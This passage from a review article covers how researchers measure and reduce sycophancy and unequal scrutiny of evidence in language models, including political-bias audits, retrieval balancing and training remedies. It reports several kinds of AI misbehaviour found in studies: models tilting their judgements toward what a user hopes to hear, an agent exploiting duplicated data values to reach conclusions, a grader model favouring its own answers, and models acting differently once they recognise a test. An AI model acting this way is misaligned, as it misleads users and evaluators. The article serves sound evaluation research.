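The results for the user who hopes for a link show why the subtraction matters. For that user, the system raised flaws in 45% of unwelcome studies and 40% of welcome ones, a gap of 5 points. The neutral gap in the same direction is 35 − 45 = −10 points, so the effect of the user is again 5 − (−10) = 15 points. An auditor who looked only at the raw gaps would think the system flattered the other kind of user five times as much.

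A test like this needs a lot of conversations. With 100 for each combination of study and user, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point result is about 19 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 400, the margin is about 9 points. Both margins assume that the conversations are independent, so they are too small if the researcher reuses a few studies many times. Using 20 different studies with 20 conversations each is usually better than using one study with 400.

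*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used a similar design in finance and found large effects. Three commercial agents analyzed identical data to decide whether a signal could predict market returns. Some instructions were neutral, and others added one sentence saying either that earlier research had found a genuine signal or that timing the market was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent concluded that the signal was real.

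| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The optimistic sentence also made positive conclusions more common when the data contained no signal. Some of this increase may be legitimate, because a statement about earlier research, unlike a hope, is a reason to change one's prior. The experiment also had no counterpart to the welcome and unwelcome studies in the table of invented numbers.

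The study does offer a good way to handle spoiled runs. Terra exploited duplicated values in the data in 17 runs with the optimistic sentence, 19 with the neutral instruction and five with the sceptical sentence. Dropping those runs would have distorted the comparison, because the instruction affected which runs were spoiled. The researchers instead counted each one in the way least favourable to their hypothesis. Refusals need the same care. If a system declines to discuss unwelcome studies more often than welcome ones, excluding the refusals could hide that bias.

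### Imperfect matches and different priors

Researchers can match invented studies almost exactly, but real studies differ in many ways at once. With real studies, the difference of differences can still measure the effect of the user, because the same two studies appear with every user and their differences in quality mostly cancel. Those differences do not cancel when comparing how the system treats the two conclusions. Experts would have to rate the methods with the findings hidden, and even then a small gap would be weak evidence of unequal scepticism.

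The system's prior is a separate problem because it varies by topic. A system that leans towards "no link" on aspartame and criticizes "link" studies may be favouring its prior, or it may be harsher on alarming findings in general. To tell which, the researcher can ask for the system's answers without documents, then choose some topics where it leans towards alarm and others where it leans towards reassurance. If the system is favouring its prior, it should be harsher on reassuring studies in the first group and on alarming studies in the second. The researcher can also compare results for invented substances, about which the system can know nothing.

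The test documents should also read like real reports. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) wrote sets of logical constraints that could not all be true. One solution satisfied more of the constraints, while another satisfied fewer but matched what a biologist would expect. Given the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-supported solution 90% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 96% of the time. When the same constraints appeared as reports from different laboratories, Opus 5 often chose the biologically expected solution instead. Sol was less affected by the change. A test that replaced studies with bare statistics could therefore miss the effect of a model's prior expectations when it reads ordinary scientific prose.

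### Ceilings

As in the MillStone tests, a ceiling effect could distort the results. A system that already points out a flaw in 95% of studies for a neutral user has almost no room to become harsher.

The researcher can prevent most of this with a pilot run, trying out the studies with a neutral user and keeping those in which the system raises flaws about half the time. Counting the flaws the system raises, instead of noting only whether it raised any, leaves more room for change. Comparing odds also helps, unless the rates are so close to 0% or 100% that a few answers decide the result.

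### Neutral users who do not seem neutral

A message that states no preference may still suggest one. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from US opinion surveys and changed only what the user said about themselves. When the user said nothing about themselves, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 questions that divide the parties. The share rose to 85% to 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat and fell to 14% to 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican.

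Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. For a user who had said nothing, the models picked the answer associated with Democrats 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a progressive Democrat. When asked who the user was likely to be, they usually described a researcher, pollster or academic, though such descriptions may not reveal what caused the answers. The models also had more room to move right than left, which probably explains part of the lopsided result. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that models treat a user who has said nothing as politically neutral.

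Comparing the two users with opposite hopes solves this problem because the calculation does not use the neutral user. In the invented example, the two users' gaps are 25 and −5 points. Half the 30-point difference is 15, the same answer as before. Suppose the system had assumed that the neutral user hoped for no link, and treated that user exactly like the one who said so. The neutral gap would be 25 points, and the effect of the user would appear to be 0 for one hope and 30 for the other, but the average would still be 15. Comparing the opposed users also halves the margin of error, to about 10 points with 100 conversations per combination.

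### Models that recognize the experiment

Models' training data includes descriptions of the classic psychology experiments and their results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran the Asch conformity experiment, in which other participants all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. With invented symbols in place of lines, the figure was 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either description.

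A researcher who gives a model the famous death penalty studies might measure what it remembers about the biased students in the original experiment. The test could also err in the opposite direction, because a model that recognizes a test of bias might take unusual care to be fair. New studies on less familiar topics reduce both risks if the prompt doesn't mention bias or an experiment. The researcher can then repeat some conversations with the purpose stated openly. A large change in the model's answers would show that knowing the purpose matters. Finding no change would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have guessed the purpose from the start.

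### Graders that share the bias

Researchers usually have another model grade the answers, because there are thousands of them, too many for people to read. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and had three of those models grade 2,419 pairs of the answers. The share of pairs judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, depending on the grader.

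One of the graders, Cohere's Command-A, rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two did. The other two showed no clear bias towards their own answers, but they applied different standards. In some pairs, the model argued for a position as requested, but listed the arguments against it only to rebut each one. Gemini 3 Flash marked such pairs as uneven. GPT-5.4 mini often marked them as even, apparently because both answers contained substantial text. Amayuelas and colleagues checked 12 of these disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini's grade in 11.

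Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar disagreement. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer just acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair as uneven.

Planted flaws make grading easier, because the grader only has to check whether an answer mentions a specific problem. Before grading, the researcher can also replace "link" and "no link" with neutral letters and hide which user received each answer, which means removing the user's message and any revealing phrases, such as "good news for your family". If the grader is still harsher towards one conclusion, that should affect every user's answers alike and largely cancel in the difference of differences. A second grader from another company and a sample graded by people can catch remaining errors.

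### Anthropic's paired prompts

AI companies already run tests of political fairness, though with simpler designs. In November 2025, Anthropic published a method that compares a model's answers to two requests from opposite political sides. Anthropic wanted Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The dataset covers 60 categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which used the same categories to generate new pairs.

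Amayuelas and colleagues reproduced the grading instructions they adapted from Anthropic's. A grader reads both conversations and decides whether the model was more willing to help one side or equally willing to help both. Declining both requests counts as equal treatment. The contents may differ, but the grader should consider how well each argument uses evidence and how persuasive it is. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic's evaluation also covers refusals and engagement with opposing perspectives. It quotes the company's acknowledgement that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

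In an April 2026 elections update, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score poorly. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the scores for the 5.5 models had reached 99% by October. In the site's own test, a grader from another company passed two Claude models on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. That is too few pairs to tell good models apart, since a model that failed 8% of the time would still pass all 36 about once in 20 attempts.

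Paired prompts are good at detecting a model that helps one side and lectures the other, but they reveal much less about how it judges evidence. Suppose nine of ten equally good studies support one side of a factual question. To write equally well-supported essays for both sides, a model might have to present the one dissenting study as equal to the other nine combined. It could get full marks by lowering its standard for the weaker side, while an honest model might lose marks for writing a thinner essay for that side.

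Amayuelas and colleagues found that models gave uneven help on 14.5% of the pairs of requests in their full set, favoring the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Even-handedness was lowest on gender, immigration and climate change. This is good evidence that the models helped one side more than the other, but it cannot show that they held the evidence to unequal standards, because the study did not use matched documents.

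### OpenAI's slanted questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason.

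The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers showed little bias when questions were neutral or mildly slanted, but more when questions were charged, especially when they were charged and liberal. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that estimate covers all conversations, the great majority of which have nothing to do with politics.

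Selective coverage is the fault closest to an uneven evidence standard. The grader looks for perspectives that an answer omits or underplays, unless the user requested only one side. But the five questions on a topic differ in substance as well as wording. On immigration, the mild liberal version is about why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, and the mild conservative version is about the costs of an open border. Fair answers to the two would contain different facts, so a difference in coverage may not come from the slant.

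OpenAI left web search out of the test because it involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. The test therefore doesn't cover how a system chooses pages, which is where the search agents in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds made many of their mistakes.

### Poli-Bias and the problem of ordinary inconsistency

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a conclusion swap by keeping the facts fixed and exchanging two countries' roles. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the swapped version, Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russian civilians in the same way. The model classifies the act under international law, rates its severity, or defends one of the countries.

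A grader scores the difference between the two answers from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria (wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and assignment of responsibility), for a total between 0 and 15. Any two long answers will differ somewhat, so a high total doesn't prove bias. Abboud and colleagues therefore ran the same test on control pairs of countries, either fictional or real with no recent conflict, and subtracted the result from the original total.

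| Model | Countries in conflict or tension | Control pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 |

All seven models in the study were less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about control countries, where there was no reason to expect favoritism. Subtracting the inconsistency found with the controls changes the ranking considerably. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-122B had similar total inconsistency, but most of GPT-OSS-20B's also appeared with the controls.

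Rewording the opening sentence without exchanging the countries provided another baseline, and this alone made the answers differ considerably. Exchanging the countries added 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 points for controls.

The test of flaws raised needs such a baseline less because it records which side the system criticizes more harshly. If a system's criticism varies at random, it will sometimes be harsher on "link" studies and sometimes on "no link" studies, so the gap will average about zero. A Poli-Bias total adds up the sizes of the differences regardless of which country they favor, so random differences never cancel out.

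Abboud and colleagues also checked their grader, Claude Opus 4.5. Hiding the countries' names from it barely changed its scores. A second grader gave totals 1.52 to 2.17 points higher but ranked the models in almost the same order, which supports the comparisons between models more than any individual total.

Some of the disparity arose because models rejected one version of the story. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension, possibly because that version contradicted what it had learned in training about the real countries. A system could likewise object that an invented sweetener study does not exist, and do so more often when the finding is unexpected given its training. The researcher should record such objections separately and repeat some runs with an instruction to treat the documents as genuine. In Poli-Bias,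 telling the models to accept the stated facts lowered the totals for both Qwen models and for MiniMax-M2.7.

In a further experiment, the user gave a nationality. The models' answers often changed, but on average they favored the user's country only slightly, and this effect was statistically significant for only one model. Poli-Bias therefore varies both the case and the user, but it covers legal arguments about invented events, not the credibility of documents.

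### Approval from both sides

A different approach is to let people on each side decide whether an answer is fair. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed that a neutral answer should win as much approval as possible from each side of a debate while winning equal approval from both. The researcher first discards any answer that could gain approval from one side without losing it from the other. Among those that remain, the most neutral answer has the smallest value of

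|approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

Stray, Yang and colleagues tried this with 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). Participants gave their position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model wrote it. Some answers were the models' usual ones, some argued for one side, and some had a short paragraph from each side's perspective.

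The two-sided answers most often came closest to the ideal. On average, approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between the two sides, and people approved of them nearly as much as of answers that argued for their own side. The usual answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals, while Grok's lean varied by issue.

These results are encouraging for disputes about values, the only kind the study covers. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions like whether to support a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. On a factual question, the same rule could reward a misleading answer. Suppose 90% of one side and 30% of the other approve of an accurate summary of the evidence, while 70% of each side approve of a vaguer one. Neither summary is more popular with both sides, so the rule picks the vaguer one because its approval gap is 0 points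 instead of 60.

Approval is also affected by people's tendency to rate research more highly when they like its conclusion, which the experiments with death penalty studies showed. If both sides dislike accurate reports of unwelcome studies, equal approval may only mean that they disliked the answer equally. People who see only the finished answer also cannot tell whether the system searched harder for flaws in one side's studies.

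### Whether even wording means even standards

A system can describe two studies in matching sentences and still give them different weights. It might write that one study found a link "but lost some participants' records" and that another found none "but also lost some participants' records". If it then multiplies the odds of a link by 1.5 for the first and divides them by 3 for the second, readers could detect the difference only from the probability it states.

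Even a measure that compares an answer with its documents can miss unequal scepticism. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each against every document. A claim counts as conflicted if one document supports it and another contradicts it. In the paper's example, four of an answer's six claims are conflicted, giving a score of 0.67, where lower is better. A second score uses the share of the relevant documents that contradict each claim.

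This test catches an answer that states "aspartame is safe" while ignoring a contrary study in the system's search results. But a document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim, so "most studies find no link, though some do" could score well. The system could write that sentence after assessing every study fairly, or after dismissing the contrary ones for flaws it had excused in other studies.

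| Test | Matched evidence for each side | Users who want each answer | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paired prompts | No | Partly, through opposite requests | Whether both requests get equally good help |
| OpenAI's slanted questions | No | Partly, through slanted wording | Five faults in the answer |
| Poli-Bias | Same facts with countries exchanged | In a separate experiment | Differences between two analyses |
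| Balanced approval | No | No, but people on each side rate the answers | Approval from each side |
| ConflictScore | No, the documents are real | No | Whether claims allow for conflicting documents |

None of these tests measures how much weight a system gives to matched studies with opposite findings, so it is unknown whether models that score high for even-handed wording also apply even-handed evidence standards. Running a paired-prompt test and the matched-study test on the same models would answer this. If a model scored 99% on the first test but raised flaws 15 percentage points more often in studies with unwelcome findings, its users would struggle to notice the bias because each answer would sound fair.

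## Methods for reducing unequal scrutiny

A remedy can change a model's instructions, the documents it receives or its training. Researchers have tested only one of the remedies below on contested questions with a working retriever. It is a rule for choosing equal numbers of documents from each side. No test of any remedy checked whether a model became equally strict with matched studies that reach opposite conclusions, so the evidence that any of them reduces unequal scrutiny is indirect.

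### Considering the opposite

General advice to be fair had little effect on the students in Taber and Lodge's experiments. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a more specific approach. They thought that people misjudge evidence because they fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, so they either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In one experiment, people assessed new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality.

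In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible did. One likely reason is that people who already feel objective, as Kunda describes, see nothing to change when told to be fair. Considering the opposite gives them a task. If they dislike a study's finding, they can ask how they would have rated the same study if it had found the reverse.

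The correction may not come from better weighing of the evidence, though. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations. People who think about an opposing possibility may split the difference, or they may feel less certain and choose a middle answer. Either response would make a biased person more moderate, but it would also pull people towards the middle when the evidence supports one side. These experiments tested people and did not involve retrieval.

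### Trying to disprove a guess

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar advice to language models. They adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which a person sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tries to discover the hidden rule they fit. The person proposes other sets of three numbers and learns whether each one fits. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes", but many other rules would give the same answer. Testing 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because a "yes" would rule out the guess. The answer is indeed "yes", since Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

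The models had 45 turns to find each rule. In some runs, the researchers prompted them to pick one property of their last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. In others, the models had to track two complementary rules, so a set that broke one rule followed the other. The table gives the average share of rules that the models found. Three Qwen3 models appear in both rows because the researchers tested them with extended reasoning on and off.

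| Models | No added instruction | Think in opposites | Two complementary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches the average for the models with extended reasoning. The instructions had much less effect on the other models, and the instruction about complementary rules seems to have made those models perform worse.

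Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models to copy the tests that a model had chosen when told to think in opposites, but left that instruction out of the training prompts. The trained models found about as many rules as models given the instruction. They also improved at a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine, but less than models given the instruction for that task.

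Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. With five chances to correct itself, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 33% for the original. The gain for the 32-billion-parameter model was small and could be due to chance. The researchers told the models each time that their last answer was wrong, so looking for a different answer was always right.

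Rule discovery is more like writing search queries and choosing pages than judging those pages. In rule discovery, the feedback is always true and one contrary result can refute a guess, whereas a document about aspartame may be wrong, and even a good study usually only makes a claim more or less likely. A model could therefore learn to look for opposing studies and still dismiss every one it finds. Jhaveri and colleagues also distinguish selecting evidence from interpreting it, and they leave question answering to future work. In Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, MiniMax opened more counter-evidence when told to look for it, but answered less accurately.

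The task also favors the advice because the hidden rule was usually broader than the guess, and in that case testing numbers that the guess excludes can expose the mistake. Only numbers that fit the guess can expose it when the rule is narrower.

An AI system can also help or hinder its user's search for contrary evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried a version of Wason's number-rule task with help from AI agents. An ordinary language model reduced discovery of the rule and inflated people's confidence about as much as one prompted to be sycophantic. When people saw an unbiased sample of examples, they found the rule five times as often. This is a reason to choose documents without regard to what the user already believes, although finding a number rule is very different from answering a contested question.

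### Equal numbers of documents from each side

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, add a step between the search and the model that writes the answer. The retriever ranks 50 documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. The software then takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a side has too few documents, the software searches further down the ranking. If there still aren't enough, it fills the remaining places with the next documents in rank order.

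The full method also warns the model in the prompt that its documents may be unbalanced, and instructs it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally instead of trusting a document because it is long or forcefully worded.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 210 contested questions covering 42 topics. The retriever searched a collection of about 52,000 documents, to which they had added accurate but one-sided material. A separate model labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 with the most heavily skewed collections:

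| What the model received | Collection skewed towards support | Collection skewed towards opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five documents and the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Balanced documents and the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Changing the documents had a larger effect than the instruction did, which is unsurprising because an instruction can't supply missing arguments. The full method also moved four other models' answers in the right direction.

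Choosing documents for variety was not a reliable substitute for the balancing rule, since different documents can make different arguments for the same side. The researchers tried a standard method that avoids picking documents with similar content. In the collection skewed towards opposition, it let in slightly fewer of the added documents than the balancing rule did, yet the answers still leaned to −0.148.

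An average near 0 does not prove that each answer was balanced, because a system that argued only for one side on half the questions and only against it on the other half would also score 0. Better evidence comes from a test on the collection without the added material. In that test, an automated grader's average rating for coverage of arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while its ratings for accuracy and support from sources hardly changed.

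This remedy had the most realistic test of any in this section, with contested questions and a working retriever. But the retriever ran one search per question on a collection that the researchers had built. A search agent on the open web could still choose slanted queries or stop early, leaving too few documents on one side for the rule to select from.

#### When the evidence is lopsided

Suppose a search returns 20 equally good studies, 18 that find no link between a sweetener and cancer and two that find a link, along with some neutral background pages. A rule that gives the model two studies from each side and one background page would create false balance, because the model would not receive the other 16 "no link" studies.

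Yang and colleagues chose questions without a widely accepted answer and treated a score of 0 as the target, so they did not test a case like this. Their instruction could add to the problem, because one side's strongest evidence may be much weaker than the other's and not deserve equal weight.

One solution would be to tell the model how many studies the search found on each side, as well as giving it examples. But the system would have to count independent, good-quality studies rather than pages, which is much harder than labelling their stance.

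Balancing the retrieved documents also doesn't change how the model evaluates them. A model could receive two studies from each side and criticize only the two that go against its bias.

### Separate thresholds for supporting and refuting passages

Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, search the retrieved passages once for support and once for refutation. Their method limits the chance of missing good evidence on either side, but does not require equal numbers of supporting and refuting passages.

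A scoring model gives each passage two probabilities, one that it supports a claim and one that it contradicts the claim. Using the same cutoff for both can miss more refuting evidence than supporting evidence. In Jenkins and Cardei's test, a cutoff of 0.7 identified a truly supporting passage for 75% of the claims that had one, but a truly refuting passage for only 54% of those that had one.

Jenkins and Cardei instead set a separate threshold for each side, using claims for which the correct passages are already known. For each of these claims, they record the highest support score that any truly supporting passage received. They then rank the *n* recorded scores from highest to lowest. To miss at most a share α of claims, the threshold is the score in position

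*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 claims and α = 0.1, *k* is 90, so the threshold is the 90th highest score. The method keeps every new passage that scores at or above this threshold. It sets the threshold for refuting passages in the same way.

If a new claim comes from the same source as the 99 others, its best supporting score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of reaching the threshold. The same holds for refuting passages. If a claim has both kinds of passage, the chance of catching both is at least 1 − 2α, or 80%.

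In a test on 2,000 Wikipedia claims with α = 0.1, the method found supporting passages for 92.1% of the claims that had them and refuting passages for 92.9% of the claims that had them. One claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. The method returned one version of the Wikipedia page, which gave 40,625 cases, as support and another, which gave 40,627, as refutation.

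The guarantee applies only if the search finds a relevant passage and the new claims resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. When Jenkins and Cardei set the threshold using a different set of claims, coverage of supporting passages fell to 78%.

Retrieving most of the good evidence also brings in a lot of other material. On average, only about 45% of the passages in a set of "supporting" evidence really supported the claim. Because the method can return an empty set, it does not force false balance as a quota can, but it might still show users weak "refuting" passages for a claim that hardly anyone disputes.

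The guarantee does not cover the final verdict. If both the supporting and contradicting sets contain passages, the verdict follows the single highest-scoring passage, so one study that clearly contradicts a claim could outweigh nine that support it less directly. With a weaker scoring model, coverage of supporting passages stayed near 88%, but verdict accuracy fell from 90% to 52%.

The main tests used checkable facts rather than contested questions, and the researchers supplied the passages. In a small pilot with real retrieval, they turned 60 claims into questions and split the resulting answers into 194 statements. The search found no evidence on either side for 142 of these statements, but the method abstained on none of those 142.

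### Training on paired political topics

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to treat opposing political topics alike. They made 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on the left and the right, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They give a model the same request about both topics in a pair, for example to criticize each one.

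The researchers measured the results in two ways. For sentiment consistency, a judge model compared the two answers side by side for differences in rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques that includes cherry-picking facts and being more sceptical of one side. For helpfulness consistency, they averaged a judge's separate ratings of each answer. Despite its name, the second measure can't detect unequal help, because a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about the same as one that partly helped both.

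The training uses separate rewards for sentiment and helpfulness. To set the sentiment reward, a judge compares the model's answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer that another model generated in advance. This reward is highest for a helpful answer midway between the two, and low or zero for an unhelpful one. The helpfulness reward increases with how helpful the answer is.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts:

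| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts | 82% | 98% |

The trained model scored higher than every leading model in the comparison on all three measures. The result on Anthropic's prompts is the most convincing because those prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. Instructions alone worked less well. Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions raised the sentiment consistency of Claude models but lowered their helpfulness by about as much.

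Rewarding the midpoint makes more sense for disputes about values than for disputes about facts, where it could create false balance. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They also suggest reducing sycophancy by training with one answer that flatters the user and one that contradicts them, but did not test this.

The topics were contested, but the models were given no documents and could not retrieve any, so the results do not show whether the trained model would scrutinize opposing studies equally.

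### Labelling the bias in training data

Developers can't always remove a bias from their training data. For example, human raters may prefer answers they already agree with. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes describing the bias in each training prompt, so that the model learns to connect slanted answers with that description. When people use the model, the prompt describes an unbiased evaluator instead.

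In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Some models saw the correct label for each article, some saw random labels and some saw none. The researchers then tested the models on 1,350 of Anthropic's prompt pairs. In these tests, they gave the models trained with correct labels the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training.

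| Llama-3.1-8B | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| Trained with random labels | 49.4% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Before this training | 82.0% |

Training with correct labels clearly worked better than the other kinds of training, but the original model was more even-handed than any of the trained models. The labels prevented some of the damage from slanted data, so they are useful only if a developer has to train on such data. The original model also refused more often, in 8.7% of cases compared with 0.5% for the model trained with correct labels.

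The second experiment was about siding with the user. Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and training sometimes rewarded it for agreeing with a wrong answer. Labels indicated how much the evaluator favored agreement. When the label indicated no preference for agreement, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.4% before training. But the method was unreliable, failing in three of the nine training runs.

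Neither experiment used retrieval, and only the political one involved contested questions. Checking a one-digit sum requires no judgement about evidence, so the second result shows only that labels can reduce agreement with users in a simple task.

### When resisting users means resisting evidence

A model that gives in to users too easily needs to resist them more, but users are sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a model to resist unsupported objections also makes it resist good evidence.

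The researchers first asked a model a question. If its answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. If its answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. In another version, the user presented the same note as their own opinion, starting with "I think". They tested four small open models on four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and mathematics.

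Before any extra training, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a plain note, and 40% to 56% when the note was presented as the user's opinion. They gave the same evidence somewhat less weight when it came from the user, even though most of them also gave in to unsupported objections very often.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist unsupported objections, to accept evidence, or both. The table shows the resulting changes, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on the fact-checking questions.

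| Training | Gave in to an unsupported objection | Accepted evidence in a plain note | Accepted the same evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist objections | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

In the worst case, training the model only to resist objections reduced good corrections by more percentage points than bad ones. Across four models and four sets of questions, this training made the model give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations. In nine of those 12, the model also accepted evidence less often in at least one version of the note, though some of the drops were small. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which seldom gave in before the training and gave in more often after it.

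Training for both goals worked well in the results shown in the table, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. For example, after this training, Llama 3.2 3B accepted evidence in a plain note 24.3 points less often on the fact-checking questions.

The two habits may be hard to separate because they use many of the same parts of a model. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons (small computing units) that contributed most to each habit on the questions about misconceptions. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the 50 were the same. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that switching off weights behind sycophancy also made models accept fewer credible corrections.

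Instructions can have the same side effect as training. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, models became less willing to accept suggestions from credible sources as well as from users. Larger drops in acceptance of users' suggestions tended to accompany larger drops for credible sources, with a correlation of 0.87 for leading models.

Ma and colleagues used factual and mathematical questions without retrieval, and their evidence always supported the correct answer. A model that believed every note would therefore have got a perfect score for accepting evidence. On a contested question, a model also has to recognize when a user's evidence is weak or other studies contradict it, so the trade-off could be better or worse.

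This drawback is a good reason to test remedies with users who are right as well as users who are wrong. *SycoBench-600* uses 600 multiple-choice items to measure whether models accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. In a similar test for documents, a user who hopes aspartame is safe could point out a real error in the French study in one conversation and an invented one in another. A model that had only learned to resist users would reject both objections.
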